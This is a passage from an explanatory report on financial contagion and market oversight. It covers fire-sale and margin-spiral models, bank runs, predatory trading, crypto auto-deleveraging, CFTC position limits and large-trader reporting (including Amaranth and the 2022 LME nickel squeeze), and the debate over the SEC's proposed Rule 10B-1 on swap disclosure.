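Under the square-root rule, the average discount on a complete sale is two-thirds of the final fall in price, and the fund can repay its debts only if its capital covers that discount. At leverage of 9, capital is 11.1% of assets. If selling everything lowers the price by 15%, the average discount is 10% and the fund can repay its debts, though its leverage more than doubles during the sale and its lenders may not wait for it to finish. If the final fall is 19%, the average discount is 12.7% and the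 fund can't repay everything. At the leverage of 12 to 13 that Archegos reported the night before its default, an average discount of about 8% would have wiped out its capital.

Accounts based on current market prices don't show this in advance, so Caccioli and colleagues propose valuing a large position at what selling all of it would bring in. They found the problem minor for the most easily traded shares but serious for some credit derivatives, even at quite low leverage. Their rule covers sales of up to about 20% of a day's trading volume, and a hurried sale would probably move prices much more.

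### When lenders raise margins

Lenders may also respond to a falling price by demanding more margin, which lowers the leverage they allow. After the 5% fall, the fund has 95 of assets and 15 of capital. At the original margin of 20%, it can hold only 75 of assets, so it has to sell 20. If its lenders raise the margin to 25%, it can hold only 60 and has to sell 35.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe a margin spiral in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. When prices fall, lenders expect larger price movements and raise margins. Traders then have to sell, which pushes prices down further. The margin spiral can occur together with a loss spiral, in which falling prices use up a fund's capital, and their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

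Lenders can have good reasons for mistakenly raising margins after a forced sale. If they knew that a price had fallen only because someone had to sell quickly, they could safely lower margins, since the price would probably recover. But they usually can't distinguish a forced sale from bad news about the asset, which would justify higher margins.

In one of the model's examples, an asset is worth 120, and with enough capital available the market can settle either at 120 or at about 94. Margins are low at the higher price, so traders can afford to buy, but at the lower price margins are too high for them to do so. If traders start with 900 of capital and lose 150, the higher price is no longer possible and the market has to settle at a much lower one, although a slightly smaller loss might have had almost no effect.

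Lenders raised margins in the crash of October 1987. One New York bank raised them from 20% to 25% for some borrowers, and the margin on a stock-index futures contract went from $5,000 to $15,000. By the end of trading on 19 October, 13 of the firms responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange had no money left to buy shares. The timing fits the model, but worse news about the economy could also have led lenders to raise margins. Exchanges can lower margins in a crisis, as Comex did with silver in March 1980.

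### Runs

In a run, lenders or customers rush to withdraw because each expects the others to do so. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model in 1983, and Morris and Shin (2001) work through a simple version in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*. In their version, a bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but has invested their money in a project that pays off later. Ending part of the project early reduces what is left for those who stay.

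Suppose a depositor who stays gains a benefit b minus the share of the other depositors who withdraw, while one who withdraws gains nothing. If b is 0.4, staying is better as long as fewer than 40% of the others withdraw. Depositors therefore all stay if they expect the others to stay, and all withdraw if they expect a run. Either expectation proves correct, even though the bank's investments are the same in both cases.

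This leaves open why expectations change. Morris and Shin therefore give each depositor a slightly different estimate of b. An undecided depositor doesn't know whether the others are more or less optimistic, so expects about half of them to withdraw. Staying is then worthwhile only if b is above roughly 0.5. If b is lower, everyone withdraws, even from a bank that would have repaid them all if they had waited. Bad news that lowers b from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to make the bank fail.

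Public news has an especially strong effect in this model because each depositor knows that the others have just learned the same thing. For example, when CoinDesk reported on Alameda's balance sheet, each FTX customer could assume that many others had read the report too. However, much of the customers' money was missing, so FTX was not a sound bank with nervous depositors.

Banks that lend to a fund are in a similar position to depositors. *Coordination Risk and the Price of Debt* (Morris and Shin, 1999) models creditors who may call in loans to a sound borrower only because they fear that others will do so first. In the model, a crisis can begin very quickly as the borrower's prospects get worse.

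### Selling before the others

Once a fund has defaulted, its lenders compete to sell the same collateral. Suppose two banks each hold 10 units of a share, and rushed sales lower its price by 1% per unit. A bank that sells before the other sells at an average discount of 5%, and the slower one at 15%. If both rush, each loses 10%. If both sell gradually, new buyers have time to arrive and each loses only 7%.

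| | Bank B waits | Bank B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A waits** | A loses 7%, B loses 7% | A loses 15%, B loses 5% |
| **Bank A rushes** | A loses 5%, B loses 15% | A loses 10%, B loses 10% |

Whatever Bank B does, Bank A loses less by rushing, and the same is true for Bank B. So both rush and lose 10%, when they could have agreed to wait and lost 7%. Archegos's banks faced much the same problem. Griffin (2021) reported that by the Friday each was acting for itself. The Hunts' lenders avoided the problem in 1980 by refinancing the family.

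Higher margins make the race less urgent because they cover more of the banks' losses. A margin of 7.5%, which Credit Suisse charged on most of its Archegos swaps, would cover the 7% loss in this example but not the 10% loss. At 20%, neither bank would lose money in any of the four cases.

Dividing a loan among more banks leaves each with less to lose, but it also means more banks competing to sell the collateral. *Liquidating illiquid collateral* (Oehmke, 2014) models this trade-off and finds that the collateral's price can fall below the level where it later settles. Oehmke recommends that lenders consider how many others hold the same collateral when they set margins, which they can do only if they know about the other lenders.

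### Trading against a fund in trouble

Other traders may also sell if they learn that a fund has to. They can often make more by selling first and buying later than by buying the fund's shares cheaply right away. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market in which the price depends on how many shares the large traders hold in total, because other investors will take more shares only at a lower price.

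Suppose a share trades at $80 and each share that large traders sell lowers the price by $1. A troubled fund has to sell 10 shares. If its rivals do nothing, the price drops to $70 and the fund gets an average of $75 per share. If a rival sells 10 shares at the same time, the price drops to $60 and both get an average of $70 per share. The rival then buys its 10 shares back at an average of $65 as the price recovers from $60 to $70. It ends with the same holding as before and a profit of $50, while the troubled fund has received $50 less than it would have if the rival had done nothing.

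The rival can also start selling before the fund is in trouble. If this lowers the price enough to cause a margin call, the fund has to sell and the rival profits. In the model, this works best when the market is thin, the fund's position is large relative to what others can buy, and only a few traders know about the position.

Some evidence comes from real markets. *Predatory Trading* cites a 2002 study by Cai, which found that traders on a Chicago exchange floor exploited their knowledge of the positions of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998. When UBS Warburg offered to hire Enron's traders without taking over Enron's positions, opponents objected that the traders would know exactly what Enron had to sell. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns on a common stock-trading strategy in August 2007 with the model's predicted price path.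 But other kinds of forced selling can also produce a sharp fall and recovery, so a resemblance is only weak evidence. Direct evidence would have to show who sold and who later bought back.

### How disclosure can start a run

Acharya and Bisin's model supports disclosure, because lenders who can see a borrower's total debt will charge more as it grows. The models of runs and predatory trading suggest that disclosure can also cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. *Predatory Trading* cites this risk as an argument against very strict disclosure rules, and *Coordination Risk and the Price of Debt* concludes that more market information does not generally solve the lenders' coordination problem.

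The timing of the disclosure accounts for much of the difference. In the five-bank example, if each bank learns the total while the fund is still small, the banks can raise margins or refuse further loans before kA(L − 1) gets close to 1. If they learn it only when the fund has 100 of assets, the fund can no longer shrink without heavy losses. Each bank also discovers that the others hold the same shares and may have to sell them, so it is sensible for each to sell at once.

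A fund that needs a short-term loan may have to explain its problem to get the money, but a lender or trader who hears the explanation can profit by selling the shares the fund holds. Archegos took this risk when it asked its brokers for a standstill.

Who receives the information also matters. A regulator that gets confidential reports has no reason to sell, and a lender can use a client's total to set margins without telling other traders what the client owns. Publishing every position would help lenders too, but it would give rivals the details they need to trade against the client. None of these models measures whether disclosure prevents more harm than it causes, which depends on how early the information arrives and what people do with it.

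### Automatic closing in October 2025

In the crypto market, software now makes many of the decisions that lenders used to make. The main crypto derivative is the perpetual future, a contract that tracks a cryptocurrency's price but never expires. Some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times on these contracts.

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) describes how an exchange closes a losing position. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 of collateral to buy $10,000 of a currency. If the price falls by 9%, $100 of the collateral is left, and the exchange automatically sells the position. If the price falls by 12% before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200, $200 more than the collateral. An insurance fund normally covers the difference. If the fund runs out, the exchange can close winning traders' positions, a process called auto-deleveraging.

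Most exchanges rank winning traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and close the highest-ranked traders' positions first, which the traders cannot refuse. Because the exchange matches winning positions against losing ones instead of selling into a falling market, it can stop a fire sale that ordinary liquidation would make worse. But some traders lose positions they had good reason to keep, such as a bet on falling prices that protected them against losses elsewhere.

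On 10 October 2025, a sharp fall in prices exhausted insurance funds, and several exchanges began auto-deleveraging. One of them, Hyperliquid, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more of winning traders' profits than it needed to cover the shortfall.

Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, question whether the winners bore a loss. They cite an analysis finding that Hyperliquid closed bets on falling prices near the bottom of the market, when those bets were most profitable. They also object that Chitra's theory treats auto-deleveraging as a direct cut in traders' wealth, whereas exchanges reduce traders' contracts. They criticize Hyperliquid for tending to close affected accounts completely, with little regard to their leverage. They propose reducing the most leveraged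 accounts first, and only partly.

The exchange knew every position on its own books and had published its rules for closing positions in advance. No bank had to decide whether to make a margin call, and no trader could persuade the exchange to wait. FTX had removed this protection for Alameda by exempting it from automatic closing. But rules that apply to everyone do not prevent a fire sale when many traders have borrowed heavily and prices fall together. Each exchange also sees only its own accounts, so if a trader has positions on several exchanges, none of them may know the trader's total position.

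The London Metal Exchange used its discretion to handle a similar problem in March 2022. When a jump in nickel prices threatened to use up the money it had set aside for defaults, it suspended trading and cancelled trades already made. Lawsuits followed, and Campbell and colleagues argue that the intervention did lasting damage to confidence in the market, which is one reason to prefer rules that traders know in advance.

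### Telling the mechanisms apart

The models show that each of these processes can happen among people who act sensibly on what they know. Several of the processes produce the same sharp fall in price, so the models can't establish which one caused a particular collapse. Telling them apart would require records that are rarely public.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Self-inflated returns | Prices rose most when the fund bought the largest share of trading, and partly reversed when it stopped |
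| Forced selling | The fund's sales followed its margin calls in size and timing |
| Margin spiral | Lenders raised margin percentages during the fall |
| Run or race among lenders | Lenders withdrew or sold because they expected others to, and said so at the time |
| Predatory trading | Traders who knew of the fund's trouble sold before or alongside it, then bought back |
| Bad news about the assets | Prices stayed low long after the forced sales ended |

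Even good records may not show whether lenders withdrew because of bad news about the borrower or because they expected others to withdraw. Morris and Shin point out that people are most likely to expect others to withdraw when the borrower is in fact weak. A study that finds weak borrowers fail more often therefore can't rule out self-fulfilling runs. Enron's accounts, for example, were false, but its trading partners also had reason to fear each other's reactions.

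Several of these processes can also happen in the same week, as they did at Archegos. To estimate how much each one contributed to the fall in the stocks Archegos had bet on, a researcher would need the times and prices of every bank's sales, which no trial or inquiry has made public.

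## Reporting by large futures traders and limits on their positions

In US futures markets, the CFTC collects large traders' positions every day and can legally cap a position before anyone has to unwind it. Exchanges have similar powers over their own markets. Those powers failed in natural gas in 2006 and in London nickel in 2022, partly because the exchanges could not see the contracts traders held elsewhere.

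### How the CFTC works out a trader's total

Brokers must report a customer's position to the CFTC once it reaches the reporting level, which ranges from 25 contracts to more than 1,000. The level depends on the size of the market and, for physical goods, on the deliverable supply, which is the amount that is of the right quality and in the right place to be delivered under the contracts. According to the CFTC, the reported positions usually make up 70% to 90% of all open contracts in a market.

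Options also count toward a trader's position. CFTC staff convert them into the number of futures that would gain or lose about as much when the price moves slightly. In one of the agency's invented examples, a company holds 1,115 corn futures plus options equivalent to another 390, so its position is 1,505 contracts.

When an account first becomes large enough to report, the broker files Form 102, which names the owner and the people who control the trading. The CFTC can then require the trader to fill in Form 40, which covers the trader's business, any hedging and any related accounts. A trader's total position must normally include every account whose trading he controls, every account in which he owns 10% or more, and the accounts of anyone who has agreed to coordinate trading with him. A company that trades independently of its owner can be exempt from being counted in the owner's total.

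Staff then compare the total with the rest of the market and with the deliverable supply. In December 1979, for example, the Hunts and the Conti group held contracts for March delivery equal to 122% of the silver in exchange-approved depositories, according to *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz 2010), a history by the CFTC's general counsel. If the information looks incomplete, the CFTC can issue a special call, which requires a trader to give more details of his positions and financial backers. It does this rarely, mostly when a trader uses several brokers.

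### Two accounts, one trader

Suppose 10 million bushels of corn are available for delivery. A contract covers 5,000 bushels, so this is enough for 2,000 contracts. The limit in the delivery month is 25% of that, or 500 contracts, and the reporting level is 250.

A trader buys 350 contracts in his own name at one broker and 350 through a company he controls at another. Each account is below the limit, but together they hold 700 contracts, or 35% of the supply. Each broker reports its account and names him as the controller on Form 102. The CFTC adds the accounts together and finds that he is 200 contracts over the limit.

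If he splits the 700 contracts equally among four accounts at four brokers, each account holds 175 and none reaches the reporting level. The exchange's figures for each broker then include his contracts but not his name.

Arthur Cutten, a notorious grain speculator of the 1920s and 1930s, avoided reporting his positions by splitting them among many accounts. Traders then had to report positions above 500,000 bushels. Cutten opened 32 accounts at seven firms in the names of friends and relatives, and kept each to 495,000 bushels or less. At one point he had a short position, a bet that prices would fall, of about 7 million bushels, which would have taken at least 15 such accounts. Today's reporting forms make this harder, but they still depend on somebody truthfully naming the person who controls an account.

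### Limits, exemptions and accountability levels

Limits are strictest in the delivery month, or "spot month", because a trader can then demand more of a commodity than sellers can find. The usual limit is 25% of the estimated deliverable supply. In earlier months, sellers have time to bring in more supply and traders have time to close their positions, so many contracts have only an accountability level. A trader may exceed this level, but the exchange can then ask about the trader's position and strategy, and order the trader to stop increasing the position or to reduce it.

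Hedgers can apply for exemptions from the limits. A mining company that sells futures on metal it is about to produce will lose on the futures if the price rises, but it will get more for the metal. In 1926 the Federal Trade Commission called hedges "self-limiting", since nobody needs to hedge more than they produce or use. In February 2010 Comex had a spot-month limit of 1,500 silver contracts, but it had granted five hedgers exemptions averaging 3,833 contracts.

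### From grain to silver to the rule of 2020

The US government first limited futures positions during the First World War, when corn traders agreed to a voluntary cap of 500,000 bushels. After the war, farmers blamed speculators for falling grain prices, and Congress argued for 15 years about permanent limits before authorizing them in the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936. In December 1938 regulators set a limit of 2 million bushels for each grain, and they added limits for cotton in 1940 and soybeans in 1951.

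Silver stayed outside this system. After Congress created the CFTC in 1974, a federal official asked Comex and the Chicago Board of Trade for data on large silver traders, and both refused. In 1977 the CFTC voted against limits on silver. After the Hunt crisis, it required exchanges, from 1981, to set limits on every contract that had no federal limit. But from 1992 it let exchanges replace many of these limits with accountability levels, first for currencies and interest rates and then for metals and energy outside the spot month.

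The financial reform law of 2010 required the CFTC to extend federal limits. A court struck down the agency's first attempt, and the CFTC adopted the current rule in October 2020. The rule sets spot-month limits for 25 major contracts, according to the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026). Only nine of them, all farm contracts with older limits, also have federal limits in other months. For the other 16, which include gold, silver, crude oil and natural gas, a trader well ahead of delivery is subject only to the exchange's rules.

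### Amaranth and natural gas, 2006

Amaranth Advisors was an $8 billion hedge fund that bet on the gap between winter and summer natural gas prices by buying contracts for winter delivery and selling contracts for other months. At times it held 40% of the winter contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), and as many as 100,000 contracts in a single month, equal to 5% of the gas the United States uses in a year. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), which draws on millions of trading records.

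NYMEX had a limit of 1,000 contracts in the last three days of trading and an accountability level of 12,000 before that. Amaranth went over the accountability level almost every month, and NYMEX usually responded by raising it. By April the level for a single month was 25,000. On 1 June an official recommended 40,000, while noting that Amaranth held "a very large percentage" of the futures in later months. NYMEX also sent Amaranth two warning letters for breaking the limit near expiry, although it had already given the fund an exemption raising that limit to 2,500.

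Amaranth's share of the market depended on which contracts NYMEX counted. In June the fund held 46% of the August futures, but only 22% when NYMEX also counted options and swaps traded on the exchange. NYMEX relied on the lower figures and took no action.

On 8 August NYMEX finally told Amaranth to cut its September position. The table shows how many contracts Amaranth had sold there for each month.

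| Date | September | October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 53,979 | 47,995 | 101,974 |
| 8 August | 48,600 | 55,650 | 104,250 |
| 9 August | 24,290 | 73,210 | 97,500 |
| 10 August | 24,277 | 63,994 | 88,271 |

At first Amaranth moved contracts from September to October. When NYMEX objected to that too, Amaranth increased its positions on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market that traded almost identical gas swaps. A law passed in 2000 exempted ICE from limits and routine oversight. Amaranth's lead gas trader, Brian Hunter, had written in April that "one thing that's nice is there are no expiration limits" there. By the end of August the fund had sold nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE, so each one-cent price move changed its profit or loss by $10 million. Prices then moved against it, and by mid-September it had lost more than $2 billion on gas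 and had to liquidate the whole fund.

NYMEX had no routine access to positions on ICE, so Amaranth's positions sometimes looked larger than they were and sometimes smaller. On 24 July NYMEX could see 24,136 contracts to buy October gas, but Amaranth had sold almost as many on ICE, leaving a net position of 2,255. For January, NYMEX saw only 48,692 of 74,297 contracts. Still, the subcommittee concluded that what NYMEX knew by the end of May was enough to justify ordering a reduction. The missing data mattered most in August, when NYMEX couldn't tell whether its order had worked. Even with the ICE data, the CFTC would have had no power to limit positions there.

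In 2008 Congress required electronic markets like ICE to adopt limits or accountability levels for any contract that plays a significant part in setting prices.

### Nickel in London, 2022

By early 2022, several producers and traders had sold large amounts of nickel forward, apparently as hedges. Four of them had short positions of 13,000 to 24,000 lots each on the London Metal Exchange (LME) and in private contracts tied to its prices. At six tonnes a lot, their positions totalled at least 312,000 tonnes, while the LME's warehouses had only about 80,000 tonnes available. The figures come from an independent review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which the LME (2023) commissioned and published.

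Most of the four had spread their positions over several brokers, and some had no contracts on the exchange. The regulator's position limits were too high to affect trading, and the LME did not find the positions through its accountability checks. On 14 February, however, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese producer Tsingshan and several of its peers had large short positions and might be caught in a squeeze.

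Russia invaded Ukraine ten days later, and metal prices rose. Producers and traders with short positions faced margin calls and began buying to close those positions, which pushed the price up further.

| London time | Nickel price per tonne |
|---|---|
| 4 March, start of trading | $27,080 |
| 7 March, start of trading | $29,770 |
| 7 March, close | $50,300 |
| 8 March, 4:49 am | $60,000 |
| 8 March, 6:08 am | $101,365 |
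| 8 March, 6:33 am | $80,010 |

The LME had automatic price bands that rejected trades too far from recent prices. At 4:49 am on 8 March, junior staff in Hong Kong switched them off because they were blocking genuine orders. Nobody told the senior managers in London, who were off duty. The LME suspended the market at 8:15 am and cancelled all of that day's trades. Margin calls based on a price of $80,000 would have come to about $20 billion and probably bankrupted several brokers, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

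The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls on extreme price movements. It also concluded that the largest cause of the volatility was the interaction between the exchange and private contracts, which the LME could not see at the time. Jane Street and the hedge fund Elliott challenged the cancellation of trades in court and lost, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*.

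The LME might have seen the private positions if it had gone ahead with a 2021 proposal that its members report them. It acknowledged after the fine that it had dropped the idea when members objected that they already sent similar reports to regulators and others. Since September 2022 it has required weekly reports, which are frequent enough to catch positions that take months to build but not to follow a three-day squeeze. It also now limits daily price moves to 12% for copper and aluminium and 15% for the other metals that traders can deliver.

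A new British regime makes exchanges responsible for setting position limits. The London Metal Exchange (LME) confirmed its version in April 2026, to take effect on 6 July (Jakubowski, 2026, *LME confirms position limits regime following consultation*). Limits apply to each trader and separately to each corporate group, and exempt traders still have a ceiling. The exchange's accountability checks also cover private contracts, according to an LME paper on the plans.

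Position limits with the usual exemptions for hedgers might not have stopped the nickel positions of 2022, since the sellers could have applied for those exemptions. Some were hedging low-grade nickel with a contract for metal at least 99.8% pure, so when the LME price soared, the value of their own product did not rise as much. Even a well-matched hedge could have left them short of cash for margin calls, as the metals dealer Philipp Brothers had feared during the silver crisis.

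### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

From 2011, the CFTC required dealers and clearing firms to file large-trader reports on swaps tied to physical commodities. It ended this requirement on 17 July 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). The trade group FIA (2025) had petitioned for the change, calling the reports onerous and duplicative and noting that the CFTC had introduced them as a temporary measure. The CFTC gave much the same reasons and said that it made limited use of the reports, FTF News reported. Firms must still keep records and answer special calls, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026).

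The LME's members had also complained of duplication in 2021, but the LME did not receive the reports they were sending elsewhere, whereas the CFTC can use the swap repositories. The change should therefore do little harm if CFTC staff regularly add up each trader's contracts in the repositories and combine them with the trader's futures. If they do so only after a problem appears, they may learn of a large position too late.

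Information about who controls an account may also be out of date. Traders are supposed to keep Form 40 up to date, but the CFTC has not enforced this since 2014 and plans to make the relief permanent, according to Dechert's *CFTC Publishes Its 2026 Regulatory Priorities Agenda* (2026). The CFTC usually asks for a new form every two or three years. Traders also do not file the reports that the aggregation rules call for, because CFTC staff have waived them since the rules were revised in 2016. A trader who gains control of an existing account could go unnoticed for some time, unless the broker reports the change or the CFTC asks.

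The daily reports on futures continue. The CFTC decided in 2024 to replace their old format, in which each record is a line of 80 characters, but brokers now have until July 2027 to switch, according to CME Group's *Position Reporting Under CFTC Part 17*.

### The evidence on whether limits work

The original grain limit came from a government study of wheat prices in early 1925. The study attributed "wide and erratic" price movements mainly to heavy trading by a few professional speculators, including five who each traded more than 2 million bushels. It found no concerted attempt at manipulation. This supports the idea that one trader can move a price without meaning to manipulate it. But large traders may be most active when important news arrives, so it is hard to say how much of the movement they caused.

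The Senate's work on Amaranth has more detailed data but a similar weakness. The subcommittee compared Amaranth's trades with daily changes in the gap between the March and April 2007 gas prices. Three of the four largest jumps came on days when Amaranth traded heavily. On 31 July the gap widened by 72 cents, and Amaranth accounted for more than half of the trading in both contracts on both exchanges. A record heat wave in July had also reduced the gas in storage. Amaranth's share of the trading was so large that it probably caused much of that day's jump, but this doesn't show how much a limit would have reduced price swings over the year.

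Silver provides a rough test of position limits. The Chicago Board of Trade adopted a limit of 600 silver contracts in October 1979, three months before Comex acted, and the price of silver still rose from about $16 to $50. The limit may have failed because buyers could use Comex or buy metal instead. The episode is evidence against limiting positions on one exchange at a time, but we can learn little from it about a limit that covers the whole market.

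A better test would compare similar commodities with and without limits, before and after the limits began. Comparing one market before and after a crisis would tend to make limits look more effective than they are, because prices usually calm down after a crisis even without limits.

The CFTC's advisers and economists have disagreed about the value of limits. In 1976 a CFTC advisory committee found them of little use and recommended closer monitoring of contracts near expiry. A year later the CFTC's economists concluded that a large enough position can affect prices, and recommended limits in vulnerable markets. Berkovitz's history clearly favours limits, and he was a counsel on the Senate's Amaranth investigation before he joined the CFTC.

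### Limits or penalties

The economist Craig Pirrong and other critics argue that limits burden honest trading and that penalties after the fact deter manipulation better. Limits apply to every large speculator, though few are manipulators, while penalties fall only on those who have done harm and, if large enough, make manipulation unprofitable. A limit can stop a trader who has correctly foreseen a shortage from buying enough to raise the price early, when users still have time to cut back. It can also leave hedgers with fewer people to trade with, as the president of the Kansas City Board of Trade warned Congress in 1921.

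It is difficult to make the penalty for manipulation large enough. If a manipulator expects to gain $100 million and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $400 million to deter him, and he must still have the money when the case ends. Bunker Hunt's settlement with the CFTC came nine years after the silver crash and cost him $10 million. Penalties for manipulation also do nothing about a trader who honestly believes in a position that is too large for the market. When the CFTC adopted its 1981 rule, it argued that a market can absorb only so much buying or selling in an orderly way, whatever the trader's motives. This argument fits the models of forced selling. But when objectors doubted that limits would help in practice, the CFTC pointed to the findings of Congress and its own long experience, and cited no measured effect.

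Limits are easiest to defend in the delivery month, when a trader with enough contracts can squeeze the sellers. For earlier months, the 1976 committee preferred monitoring to limits, and accountability levels are a form of monitoring. NYMEX repeatedly raised Amaranth's level, and the LME's checks missed the nickel positions entirely. Fixed limits would have given NYMEX less discretion to accommodate Amaranth, but ICE had no limits at the time, so Amaranth could have moved there sooner.

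## The dispute over reporting swaps and fund borrowing

When Archegos failed in March 2021, no US regulator could add up one trader's equity swaps across all brokers, as the CFTC does every day for futures. Dealers did not have to report individual equity swaps until 8 November that year. A month later the SEC proposed Rule 10B-1, which would have required anyone with a very large swap position to disclose it publicly. Hedge funds objected strongly, and the SEC dropped the proposal in 2025.

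### Why a list of trades is not a position

Dealers have 24 hours to report a new swap to a repository. The repository publishes the price and size but not the names, because US law bars it from revealing anyone's market positions. The SEC can see the names, but each report describes a trade, so its staff have to work out the position themselves. Suppose a repository receives these reports of swaps on one company's shares:

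| Report | Client | Bank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fund A | First | +$120 million |
| 2 | Fund A | Second | +$100 million |
| 3 | Fund B | Third | +$110 million |
| 4 | Fund A | First | −$20 million |

If the same manager controls both funds, the total is $310 million, but a search for Fund A alone finds $200 million. If the second bank used a different code for the shares, the search may find only $100 million. The manager may also own some of the shares outright, and the repository does not record those holdings.

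The SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis regarding the proposed reporting thresholds* (2023) describes how SEC staff tried to rebuild swap positions from about a year of real reports. They had to delete impossible entries, such as reports of more than $1 trillion or in currencies that do not exist. They could not match 28% of the securities to a standard code, so they left out the swaps on those securities, which made up about 15% of the total value. Staff also looked for investors who had filed a Schedule 13D on a company and held swaps on it. They found 11 such filings by matching names by computer, and six more by hand in which the swaps belonged to an affiliate.

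The Risk.net article *Archegos shows up US swaps reporting shambles* had predicted that faults in the data would keep the new reports from solving the problem. That may be too pessimistic, because the reports can probably still help confirm a suspicion, even if they are less useful for raising one. An examiner who already suspects one client can check its affiliates by hand, which the staff could not do for 8,500 market participants.

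### What Rule 10B-1 would have required

The SEC's commissioners voted three to two, along party lines, to propose the rule on 15 December 2021, according to Dechert's *SEC Proposes to Require Reporting of Large Security-Based Swap Positions* (2022). The published proposal (SEC, 2022) covered "any person", registered or not, so a family office would have had to report. Holders would have had to include the swaps of companies under common control, and the rule would have treated people acting together as a group.

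An investor with equity swaps would have had to file after passing either of two thresholds:

| Test | Threshold for swaps on one company's shares | When shares and other derivatives also count |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $300 million | Once the swaps pass $150 million |
| Share of the company | More than 5% of the class of shares | Once the swaps pass 2.5% |

The value test added bets on rising and falling prices together, so $75 million of each counted as $150 million. The SEC reasoned that a client with opposite swaps at two banks can't necessarily use what one bank owes it to pay the other. $300 million is 5% of a $6 billion company, so the value test would have applied first at larger companies and the percentage test at smaller ones. Separate thresholds covered swaps on debt.

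The holder would have had to file by the end of the next business day, and again whenever the position changed by 10%. The filing would have appeared immediately on the SEC's public website, with the holder's name, the size of the swap position and any related shares, but not the names of the banks.

Archegos would have exceeded the thresholds long before it collapsed. At the start of 2021, its ViacomCBS position alone was 22 times the value threshold. A bank that wondered who was behind the other banks' holdings of GSX could have looked it up instead of relying on Archegos's head trader.

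Relatively few investors would have had to file. On an average day in the staff's sample, 97 market participants, including dealers, had at least one position above $300 million, and 90 had one above 5% of a company. The 868 positions above $300 million were about 0.3% of all open positions. These counts are probably too low because the staff could not match some affiliates and securities.

### The case for publishing positions

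Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues in its *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC’s Proposal on Swaps/Derivatives/13-F* (2022) that investors should have to disclose positions that work like shares in the same way as shares. An investor who owns 6% of a company must disclose the stake, but one with cash-settled swaps on 6% need not. European countries accepted the case for equal treatment when they began counting swaps towards their disclosure thresholds.

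The letter also points out that if Archegos's positions had been public, other shareholders and ViacomCBS's managers could have seen that it was driving up the share price, and how exposed they were if it had to sell. This is a good reason to publish positions rather than report them only to a regulator. ViacomCBS sold new shares at $85 in the week Archegos failed, and the price fell to $48 within days. The buyers were not Archegos's lenders and had no way to ask about its swaps.

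The group's other main example is less convincing. In September 2019 the activist fund Elliott announced a $3.2 billion stake in the telephone company AT&T, made up of shares and "economic equivalents", but its quarterly filing showed only $118 million of shares. The whole stake was only about 1% of AT&T, so Elliott could have bought it all as ordinary shares without filing a Schedule 13D.

Treating swaps and shares equally therefore supports the 5% test better than the $300 million test. At a company worth $300 billion, a shareholder can buy $15 billion of shares before reaching 5%, which is 50 times the proposed reporting threshold for swaps. Snow (2023), in *The SEC’s Proposed Rule for Reporting Large Security-Based Swap Positions*, notes that many commenters objected to this mismatch and to the deadline of one business day for reporting swaps, when shareholders then had ten calendar days.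 The $300 million test is easier to defend as a protection for banks, because a bank's loss depends on how much the client owes, not on the percentage of a company the client has bet on.

### The case against

The Managed Funds Association (2022), whose members manage nearly $1.6 trillion in hedge funds and similar investments, called their positions and trading strategies their most valuable intellectual property. Suppose a fund researches a company and decides to take out $900 million of swaps on it, but has to publish its position once it reaches $300 million. If others copy the fund and the price rises by 2% before it buys the rest, the remaining $600 million will cost an extra $12 million. A fund that expects this may spend less on research, and prices would then reflect less information about companies.

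Rivals might also trade against the holder. The association cites *Front-Running of Mutual Fund Fire-Sales*, a 2012 paper by Dyakov and Verbeek, as evidence that public information about funds exposes them to predatory trading. Mutual funds forced to sell differ from a healthy fund that holds swaps, so the paper supports the worry about funds in trouble better than the one about copying.

The association's most effective argument was that the SEC had not explained why it should treat swaps differently from other positions that are reported confidentially. In the 2008 crisis, the SEC had kept reports of short positions confidential, partly for fear that publishing them would encourage imitation and make prices more volatile. The CFTC's large-trader reports and the brokerage industry's reports on large options positions are also confidential.

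It also accused the SEC of estimating the cost of filling in forms while ignoring the cost of revealing positions. Two of the SEC's other figures conflict. The SEC looked at 652 mutual funds and similar funds that held total return swaps, and reported that their swap holdings averaged $10.6 million per fund and that 16% of the funds held $300 million or more. But that 16% alone would bring the average to at least $48 million. The $10.6 million may be the average for a single swap. The funds held about 33 swaps each, which would make the average fund's total roughly $345 million.

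Activist investors feared that early disclosure would make their campaigns unprofitable. The new rule would have significantly affected those who rely on swaps, but not most activists. The SEC staff found that at most seven activists had a swap position above $300 million on any one day, and at most 15 had one above 5% of a company. But among nine Schedule 13D filings where the investor already held swaps, five investors would have had to disclose earlier. An adviser quoted in The Deal's *SEC Evaluation of Swap Disclosures Misguided* said some investors clearly held derivatives above the 5% level at large companies.

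The association argued that a lack of public information had not caused the Archegos losses, citing Credit Suisse's inquiry. That argument is fair for Credit Suisse, but less fair for the banks that lent more because Archegos gave them false answers.

### Telling only regulators or lenders

The association said it would accept confidential reporting to the SEC if the agency still thought a rule was necessary. Confidential reports would remove most of the risk of copying and predatory trading, but the cost of preparing them and the chance of a leak would remain. The holder would also have to list its affiliates, shares and options, which would give the SEC information the repositories lack.

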